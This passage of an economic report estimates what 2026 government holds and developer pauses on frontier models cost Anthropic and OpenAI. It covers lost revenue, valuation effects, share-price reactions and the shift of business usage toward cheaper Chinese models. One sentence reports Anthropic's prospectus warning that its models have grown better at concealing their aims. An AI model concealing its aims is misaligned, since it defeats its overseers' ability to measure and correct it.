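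The slowdown has other possible explanations. Mowshowitz reports that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the models most Claude customers were using, and mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Anthropic also reported that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That is several times the estimate above for the Fable hold, but it explains little of the fall from 144%, since growth would have been about 52% without the reductions and discounts.

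Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told the Financial Times that data-retention rules imposed by the Trump administration had hampered Fable's adoption. Such rules govern how long a developer keeps what customers send to a model, and many companies are strict about this. The effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of the order. If the government made them a condition of Fable's return, its intervention kept costing Anthropic sales long after 1 July, and an estimate that counts only the 19 days Fable was unavailable omits those losses.

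The hold's effect is even harder to see in Anthropic's profit. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. According to Nolan, the company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity, and also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares.

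### OpenAI's rebound and its flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, nearly the same percentage growth as Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a stronger focus on AI agents. The company's run rate passed $40 billion in August, 35% more than at the start of the quarter, so it was about $30 billion when the limit on GPT-5.6 began. The run rate reached about $50 billion at the end of September.

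These run rates come from different reports and may use different methods. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue figure came down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a change in accounting treatment. That revision is much larger than any plausible effect of a short delay.

The limit on GPT-5.6 probably cost OpenAI some sales, because customers wanted the model. People with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that its July launch had boosted the company's performance after a sluggish start to the year. The increase in the run rate from about $30 billion to $40 billion is worth roughly $28 million a day. If GPT-5.6 had produced the whole increase immediately, each week of the limited preview would have cost OpenAI about $200 million. The real cost was lower, since the increase built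 up over weeks and the price cuts and other products contributed to it.

Most of OpenAI's new revenue came from businesses, the customers whom the preview had kept waiting. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters, reaching about half of the total. This implies that businesses provided about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. Consumer revenue grew much more slowly, as one would expect if most of it comes from subscriptions.

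OpenAI's training pauses took no product off the market, so any cost would come later, and a strong third quarter does not show that the pauses were harmless. Some of that cost may have appeared in the autumn. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for the two months through the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

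The pauses are one of several possible reasons OpenAI missed its internal projection by 20%. Customers still had a new OpenAI model to buy, released at the end of September, but Google and Anthropic launched strong competing models in October and November. OpenAI had also cut its prices, which lowers revenue unless customers use much more. The projection itself may have been too ambitious, particularly if OpenAI made it during the rebound.

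### What the companies say about the cost

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could again impose restrictions like those of June, according to Business Standard. The warning does not include an estimate of the sales lost in June.

The prospectus also uses a stronger phrase, "material revenue losses", for two events that came before the hold on Fable 5. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Anthropic has said the designation could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, far more than a 19-day hold on one model is likely to have cost.

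The two disputes also overlapped, which complicates the June figures. On 15 June, three days after the Fable order, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute over military use began (Fortune, 2026). Any revenue that Anthropic lost this way in June was unrelated to Fable 5 but would lower the same monthly total.

OpenAI's August statement gave no dollar figure for the "great cost" of its slowdown either. Outsiders can't convert its 20% estimate for monitoring into dollars without knowing how much work OpenAI monitors. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but this covers everything the company does. Its adjusted operating loss fell relative to revenue, from 150% to 109%.

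### Data that would isolate the cost

Anthropic could probably estimate its own loss fairly well from daily sales by customer and model. It could start with the customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and compare them with similar customers who had not yet tried it. Let F₀ and F₁ be the average daily spending of the Fable users on all Claude models, before the launch and during the shut-off, and let N₀ and N₁ be the same averages for the others. The effect on the early users is then

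(F₁ − F₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

Subtracting the second bracket removes whatever affected both groups, such as general growth in AI use or a seasonal lull. A negative result would mean that the early users cut their spending, or increased it less than the others did. The comparison works only if both groups' spending would otherwise have grown at the same pace. Customers who try a new model in its first three days are probably growing faster than most, which would hide part of the loss.

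This method also leaves out everyone who would have started using Fable 5 later in June. Anthropic could estimate their lost spending from the model's first 19 days after the relaunch, matching the 19 days it lost, and subtract spending that customers moved from older Claude models. The estimate would be imperfect because GPT-5.6 and the July price changes affected the relaunch. To count permanent losses, the company would have to follow the early users for several more months and compare how many left with the other group.

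Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone, so it has no group of ordinary customers who kept access to compare with those who lost it. The U.S. government's order would have cut off only foreign customers, and the difference between their spending and that of American customers would have measured the effect fairly directly. OpenAI can compare the trusted partners who used GPT-5.6 during the preview with the customers who had to wait, but the government approved those partners one by one, so they are unlikely to resemble the rest of OpenAI's customers.

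## How investors priced the risk of a blocked model

The 19-day shut-off of Fable 5 probably cost Anthropic between $84 million and $140 million in sales, about one ten-thousandth of the company's valuation at the time. The order could still lower that valuation by billions of dollars, because it depends on the profits investors expect over many years, and they now had to account for the risk that the government would block a model again.

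### Why a short hold can move a company's value

The hold itself explains only a small loss of value, even on a very pessimistic view. If it delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by 19 days, and investors discounted those profits at 12% a year, the company's value would fall by 1 − 1.12^(−19/365), or about 0.6%. Anthropic was valued at nearly $1 trillion in June (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*), so the loss would be about $6 billion.

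Repeated holds would reduce the company's value further, by about 2.9% for five of the same length in quick succession. Investors in June could not know how often the government would use this power. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected Anthropic and the government to settle their dispute within 48 hours, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". The dispute took longer than that to settle, and no second directive had followed by early December.

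A hold can also delay a share listing, and Anthropic was preparing one when the order came. A listing raises cash and lets employees and early investors sell their shares. A company that misses its planned date may have to sell in a worse market. Anthropic could probably have afforded to wait, since it had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus.

The largest effect may come through the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors demand for putting money into a company. For a company whose profits grow steadily, a standard formula gives the value as

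V = C / (k − g)

If a company's profits grow steadily, its value is next year's cash profit divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth rate. With a demanded return of 12% and growth of 7%, the company is worth 20 times next year's profit. If fear of government orders raises the demanded return by a quarter of a percentage point, the value falls by 4.8%, or $48 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Anthropic's profits are far from steady, so the example shows only how sensitive a valuation is to small changes in perceived risk.

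### FutureSearch's forecasts

The forecasting company FutureSearch predicted Anthropic's revenue, listing date and market value before the June order. It repeated the forecasts on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, and updated two of them on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion | – |
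| Market value 90 days after listing, low end | $750 billion | $627 billion | about $720 billion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Median listing date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of the range for the listing date | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% | – |

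FutureSearch thought Anthropic had a 10% chance of being valued below the low end. It raised its median during the ban for an unrelated reason. SpaceX had just listed at $1.77 trillion, which FutureSearch took as a sign that investors would pay more for very large AI companies.

FutureSearch thought the order threatened Anthropic's listing more through disclosure requirements than through lost demand. Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best model at short notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews American prospectuses, would examine that disclosure closely, and one extra round of questions could push the listing into 2027. FutureSearch also raised its estimate of the probability of a lasting conflict with Washington, in which the best models stay restricted, from 10% to 22%.

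A common shortcut for averaging such a forecast is to weight its low, middle and high points at 30%, 40% and 30%. With these weights, the fall in the low end alone cuts Anthropic's expected value by about $37 billion, or 3%, which is more than 250 times the estimated loss of sales. After the order ended, FutureSearch reversed about three-quarters of the fall in the low end. It kept the rest because investors now knew that the government could issue such an order.

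These numbers are one forecaster's judgements, and another could reasonably have given quite different ones. The ranges are also very wide. In June, FutureSearch's 80% range for the market value ran from $627 billion to $1.84 trillion. Its median forecast for the return of Fable 5 was 22 July, three weeks later than the actual date, so it may have been somewhat too pessimistic about the whole dispute.

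Traders gave their own estimate through contracts that let them bet on Anthropic's value before its IPO. One such contract fell 3.7% after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. This is close to the 3% from FutureSearch's numbers, but the match is probably a coincidence. Open positions in the contract totaled about $8.6 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's valuation. A single trader can move a market that small, and nobody could correct a wrong price by trading real shares on an exchange. The contract had also reached record highs above $1,800 in the days after Fable 5's launch, so part of the fall may have reversed that rise.

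### What the prospectus told investors

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. The company warns of new restrictions like those of June. It also says that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers may delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September.

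Regulation could hurt Anthropic even if the rules are the same for every American developer. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports the company's warning that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries innovate and grow faster. Future American rules could also limit how Anthropic deploys its models or stop it from serving customers linked to China.

The prospectus also treats some of Anthropic's own commitments as risks, which are hard to separate from the risk of government action. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, Anthropic refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against other goals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines its public purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI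 responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested shortly before the June order that this could make some investors pay less for the shares.

Ordinary shareholders who object when Anthropic's leaders hold back a model can sell their shares, but they are very unlikely to win a vote against the delay. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects the majority of its board, and a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

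Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at concealing their aims, which may make their alignment harder to measure. It adds that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Either problem could lead to a much longer hold than the one in June, and a developer that can't show a model is safe has a weak case for putting it back on sale.

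Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought it implied that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to competitors unless it used AI to speed up its own research. On 30 November, five weeks after publishing the prospectus, Anthropic unilaterally postponed its next pretraining run. This must have surprised investors who shared Mowshowitz's reading, and share prices react mainly to news that investors did not expect.

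### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It also sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. The listing raised $81 billion, making it the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If investors had paid 5% less per share, Anthropic would have had to sell about 52 million more shares to raise the same amount.

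The date was about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's June median and was consistent with its July update. It doesn't show whether 88% or 78% was the better probability, because a November listing was quite likely under both.

The value is harder to compare with FutureSearch's forecast, because reporters count Anthropic's shares in different ways. Oreskovic's figure of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares at the listing price of $83. In *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, the Korean reporter 정 (2026) gives a value of $1.42 trillion at a later price of $106.45, which implies only about 13.3 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and other investors have yet to receive. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion by the smaller count, almost exactly FutureSearch's median, and much more than the median but still within the forecast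 range by the larger one. The forecast is for February 2027, 90 days after the listing.

Anthropic's valuation shows no obvious lasting discount for the June order. It was about 21 times the company's run rate in June and about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue in November. Buyers might have paid more without the order, but Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply since June, which would normally lower the multiple.

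### The share price after the November postponement

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. Economists use event studies to judge how much of such a move comes from the news. They subtract the return that the share would probably have had anyway:

A = R − (a + bM)

A share's abnormal return is A = R − (a + bM), where R is the share's return on the day, M is the market's return, and a and b describe how the share has moved with the market in the past. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index (a = 0 and b = 2), the abnormal return was about 13%.

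The 13% figure is not a reliable measure of how much investors thought the delay reduced the company's value. The b of 2 is a guess, since the shares had traded on only six days before the announcement and researchers normally use months of prices to estimate it. The shares were also extremely volatile, with several large moves that did not follow a new hold or pause. They closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and were down 14% early the next day (Moadel, *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads*, 2026). Early on 24 November they were down another 9%, which took them below $83 (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). They rose 11% on 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*,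 2026).

The timing on 30 November also points to other causes. Amodei's essay was already public, so investors could react to it as soon as trading began. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares were up about 7% at the open. More than half of the day's gain came later.

Investors had other news to trade on. A rumour had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, which would suggest that it had a very strong unreleased model. (Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.) 정 mentions bargain hunting after the previous week's fall and the view that stronger safety measures had raised trust in the company. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last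 day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) also cites good economic data and a favourable report by the bank Jefferies on Google's Gemini Neon model.

Most companies that supply AI chips, memory and computing power also rose. Broadcom gained 3.8%, Micron 6.7%, Amazon 1.8% and Nvidia 1.4%, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, was up almost 9% during the day, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026). SpaceX, which has a large computing contract with Anthropic, rose 1.9%, but it was also in the news for a possible merger with Tesla.

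The suppliers' gains suggest that investors did not expect the delay to reduce demand for computing. That would be sensible, because Anthropic has already committed to most of its spending on computing power. However, AI shares had been recovering since the previous week, which may have hidden a small negative effect.

Subtracting the average move of other AI shares would not solve the problem. Investors widely treat Anthropic as a proxy for the whole sector, as Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) points out. If Anthropic's jump raised the other shares, subtracting their gains would also remove part of the effect of the news.

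The delay probably cost too little to show up in such a volatile share price. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by 42 days, the same calculation as before gives a loss of about 1.3%, which daily moves of 9% or more would hide. The shares kept rising afterwards and reached $112.71 on the morning of 2 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

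The day's trading also gives no hint of how investors would react to a new release hold, because Anthropic had postponed only training.

### The market fall after Kimi K3

A strong competing model seems to have moved share prices more clearly than any of the American holds did. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which by its own tests came close to the best American models. The falls over the following day were large, according to the newsletter Memorandum's *China Keeps Reaching The Frontier*:

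| Company | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Chinese AI developer | 28% |
| MiniMax | Chinese AI developer | 16% |
| SoftBank | Japanese investor, often treated as a proxy for OpenAI | 9% |
| TSMC | Taiwanese chipmaker | 7% |

Apple briefly replaced Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. In January 2025, a similar shock caused by the Chinese company DeepSeek had cut Nvidia's market value by 17%, or $589 billion, in one day.

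Shares in the two Chinese developers fell furthest, so investors apparently saw Kimi K3 as a threat to other Chinese models at least as much as to American ones. This makes sense if customers who want a cheap model choose mainly among Chinese developers. However, the price changes are not adjusted for movements in the rest of the market. TSMC had also just reported its quarterly results, which can move a share price by themselves.

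Nobody can calculate the same effect for Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither had listed shares in July. SoftBank is a poor substitute because it owns many other companies. Comparing SoftBank's 9% fall with the 3.7% fall in the Anthropic contract also doesn't show that investors fear Chinese models more than government orders.

Event studies work much better with many similar events, because unrelated news tends to average out. The American holds of 2026 are too few and too different for that. A single event can still give useful evidence if it is a surprise, little else happens that day and the affected companies have long trading histories. The June order was at least a surprise. Anthropic announced it on a Friday, so if investors expected it to send customers to Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax should have risen more than the rest of the market on Monday 15 June.

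## Where customers go when an American model is withheld

A customer who cannot buy a new American model can choose an older model from the same developer, another American developer's model, or a Chinese model, or buy nothing for now. China gains directly only when the customer chooses a Chinese model, and it gains much less money than the American developer loses.

The work that Anthropic lost during the Fable 5 shut-off was worth $84 million to $140 million. If a quarter of it went to Chinese models that cost a fifth as much, Chinese developers would have earned about $4 million to $7 million. They may earn nothing from a company that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented servers. In that case China mostly gains influence, because the company's engineers get used to building on a Chinese model and may choose its successor too.

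A hold on one American developer pushes fewer customers to Chinese models than a hold on all of them. While Fable 5 was off the market, dissatisfied Claude customers could still switch to OpenAI or Google. If every American developer had to stop releasing new models, customers could keep using the existing ones, but only foreign developers, mainly Chinese ones, would be releasing better models. This would matter little in the first few weeks, but after several months Chinese models might overtake the American ones still on sale.

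The closest thing to a general hold on American frontier models came in the last week of June, when the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overlapped. That month the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM 5.2. The Chinese reporter 许 writes in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* that it came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Fable 5 would have been a much stronger competitor to GLM 5.2, but nobody could buy it during those days.

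### Chinese models' share of use

Most public figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter and count tokens.

| Period | Whose use | Chinese share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | American companies | 4.5% |
| 8 February to about early July 2026 | American companies | at least 30% every week, peak 46% |
| Mid-April 2026 | All users, leading vendors only | 52%, up from 15% a year earlier |
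| First week of July 2026 | American companies | 63% |
| July 2026 | American companies | about 60% |
| 7 to 13 September 2026 | All users | about 48% |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | All users | about 53% |

Park takes the first two figures from a CNBC investigation, and CodeSOTA (2026) calculated the April figure. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) takes the July figures from GuruFocus and Bloomberg. The autumn shares are calculated from the weekly volumes in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These volumes seem to cover only the most popular models, so the true Chinese share in autumn was probably higher. The rows do not form a single series, so the lower autumn figures do not prove a decline.

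OpenRouter's data probably overstates Chinese models' gains in the wider market, because its users can easily switch models and the data leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models, which customers cannot download, still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. If they had the remaining 22% of tokens and about 75% of the spending, their average token cost about ten times as much as an open-weight one.

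By November, software agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54% of spending. An agent rereads the same instructions and files at every step, so its average request in October carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's. A few companies that run agents on a cheap Chinese model can therefore raise the Chinese share of tokens a lot without spending much. Justin Summerville, who works on OpenRouter's data, told CNBC that the new open models had proved practical for all but the most complex tasks. American developers seem to be losing cheap, high-volume work and keeping most of the expensive work.

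Even spending data miss companies that download a model and run it themselves. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China. It puts Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve millions of requests or none, but the report also describes what three American companies do with the models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

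- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.
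- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. This also limits the use of Ramp's payment data as evidence of a move to those models.

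The chairmen attribute adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Both are Republicans and had little political incentive to blame a Republican administration's order, but companies give similar reasons. *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes firms that switched to cut a fast-growing expense. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that companies increasingly want cheaper AI that they can control and adapt, which at present often means a Chinese model.

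### Did the June order raise the Chinese share?

American companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose around the time of the order, from a peak of 46% in CNBC's data to about 60% in July, though some of the difference may come from how each outlet counted.

Requests that would have gone to Fable 5 can explain only a small part of such a rise. Even after the relaunch, the model made up only 6% of Anthropic's tokens in Ramp's data. If Chinese models had 46% of American companies' tokens, Anthropic supplied the other 54%, and every request meant for Fable 5 went to a Chinese model, the Chinese share would have risen by 6% of 54%, or about three percentage points. The order could have had a larger effect only if it also drove customers away from models still on sale.

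Some customers may also have left American models that the order did not cover. According to Digital Today, an Anthropic model, apparently Opus 4.7, was still among OpenRouter's five most popular in the week to 15 June. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese models held all five places for the first time in July. The order did not cover Opus 4.7, so customers who left it had some other reason. They could have feared the next order, but they could equally have left because of price or a newer model.

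The Chinese share was also rising long before June. Chinese models accounted for at least 30% of American companies' tokens in every week from early February. Across all users, Chinese models have led American ones every week since about the start of May, six weeks before the order, according to Yicai. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cited "growing adoption" of Chinese models on 29 April.

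Other events in June could also have sped up the trend. GLM 5.2 had the fastest adoption of any model that year at Vercel, which hosts software and routes requests to AI models. In the first full week after launch, its average daily tokens rose about 27-fold and the number of customers using it rose about 80-fold. Digital Today links the growing gap to American companies' move away from flat-rate plans. Under a flat rate, extra requests cost the customer nothing, so using a cheaper model for them saves money only once the plan changes.

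The startup Lindy also left Claude for DeepSeek in June, but its move isn't clear evidence that the order drove customers away. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, attributed the decision to cost and said the company's cost curve had fallen "to the floor".

American launches may still win back some customers from Chinese models. In the week to 22 November, soon after the three American flagship launches, Chinese models' volume on OpenRouter fell by 6.7% while total volume rose by 8.2%. That is consistent with such an effect, but one week is very little evidence. If the effect is real, holding back an American model would delay those gains.

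### What a finished task costs

Amazon (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, and Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released on 1 December. It used its own software engineering tasks, which it kept out of Ergo's training data. Amazon treats Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights in late October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

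| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at the first attempt | 85.3% | 65.4% | 58.6% |
| Cost per attempt | about $14.10 | $1.41 | $1.58 |
| Cost per solved task | about $16.50 | $2.16 | $2.70 |
| Cost per task if a person repairs each failure for $100 | about $29 | about $36 | about $43 |

The Opus cost is calculated from Amazon's claim that Ergo did the work at a tenth of the price, as reported in The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The third row shows the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

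Opus costs about six times as much as Kimi per solved task, but it can still be the cheaper choice when failures are expensive. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and a failure costs h to repair, the expected cost of a task is

c + (1 − p) × h

Opus costs the same as Kimi when h is about $47, and the same as Ergo when h is about $64. An engineer can easily earn more than either amount in an hour. For work where a failure does little harm, such as a first draft of a support summary, the cheap model is clearly the better choice.

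A company can also use both models, trying Kimi first and sending only the failures to Opus. This costs $1.58 + 0.414 × $14.10, or about $7.40 per task, roughly half the cost of using Opus for everything. It should solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone, provided that the company can detect failures cheaply, for instance with automatic software tests. Anthropic still receives almost 80% of the money, even though the Chinese model attempts every task.

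Amazon has an interest in a test that favors Ergo, and other tests give different results. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi scored 77.9, Ergo 74.2 and Opus 71.3. On Amazon's set of very long tasks, Opus scored 60.1, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. So a company's best choice depends heavily on how long and difficult its tasks are.

The price difference also varies a lot. A task in Artificial Analysis's general index costs $2.11 with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and $5.98 with Opus 5.5 at its highest setting (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*; *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). Kimi is about 65% cheaper there, partly because its tokens cost half as much and partly because it generates 42% fewer. On a test of office work, however, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

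### A model that can disappear overnight

The June order gave businesses a reason other than price to avoid American models. A company that builds its customer service on a single model is in serious trouble if the developer has to withdraw that model overnight, but nobody outside the company can switch off a copy it has downloaded to its own servers.

Foreign customers, whom the order targeted, had the most reason to worry. Roytburg reports that the cloud analyst David Linthicum expected some of them to gradually switch to AI developed in their own countries, but thought that only China had its own and that Europe had "no real answer". Amazon's test supports that view. Large 4, an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral, solved 39.4% of the tasks, less than half of Opus 5.5's share and well below Kimi's. A European company that wants to depend less on Washington could therefore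 easily end up using a Chinese model.

There is little sign that American customers left because of the order. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose in both June and July in Ramp's data, which don't cover Europe. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) also mentions Coinbase and Shopify as users of Chinese models, but they too wanted to cut costs. The Pentagon said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", but it had already been in a dispute with Anthropic for months.

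Customers probably respond to this kind of risk more often by adding a second supplier than by leaving, because adding one costs less and also protects against ordinary outages. The second supplier can be American, but in June a company that wanted a strong downloadable model had few good American options. Even the November House report cites an independent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

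Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, makes that choice easier. In *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026), Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, says there was a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation. The article also lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection. Companies can run, modify and redistribute Ergo without paying a licence fee, but a provider whose group has revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to it.

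Chinese models also carry political risks. The Rundown AI mentions possible American restrictions on Chinese AI companies, and the House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. The chairmen also report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. Downloaded copies would keep working, but customers might not get the next version.

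Customers who move to a Chinese model can often move back. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

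## The argument that holding back American models helps China

An American delay can help a Chinese developer that wins no new customers, because it gives the developer time to catch up. Opponents of delays mostly have this in mind when they warn about China, and their argument has four premises:

- American developers slow down.
- Chinese developers do not.
- The American lead is short enough for the delay to matter.
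- A lost lead is hard to regain.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in an essay on 10 August 2026. He warned against "any policy that slows American model releases — even by a month", which he thought could seriously endanger American leadership while foreign models advanced rapidly. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the essay describes technological leads as measured in weeks.

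Around the same time, Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia told Politico that if America slowed down, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down" (quoted in Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued against Amodei's first essay on 16 September and called slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Critics of the June restrictions reasoned similarly. Even Anthropic makes a version of this argument, warning in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere innovate faster.

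Some of these people have a commercial interest in speed. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, and Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). Meta had also held back a model of its own, but Zuckerberg still rejected an industry-wide slowdown because, he said, companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, September 2026). He thinks each company should handle safety itself (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026), so he objects to rules and agreements more than to delay. But a month's delay has the same effect on the race with China whether a company or a government chooses it.

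### Sales, technical lead and standards

"Helping China" can mean that America loses sales, its technical lead or influence over standards, and a delay can cause one of these losses without the others. Lost American sales bring China little money. The technical lead is how many months or years Chinese developers are behind American ones. A country gains influence over standards when others build on its products, because technical rules tend to follow what is already in use.

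| | Sales | Technical lead | Influence over standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release hold | Falls from the first day | Little direct effect while training continues | Falls if developers build on a Chinese model in the meantime |
| Access limit on foreigners | Falls abroad | Little direct effect while training continues | Most exposed, because the excluded customers are all foreign |
| Training pause | No effect at first | Shrinks by up to the length of the pause | Falls later, if the next model is late |

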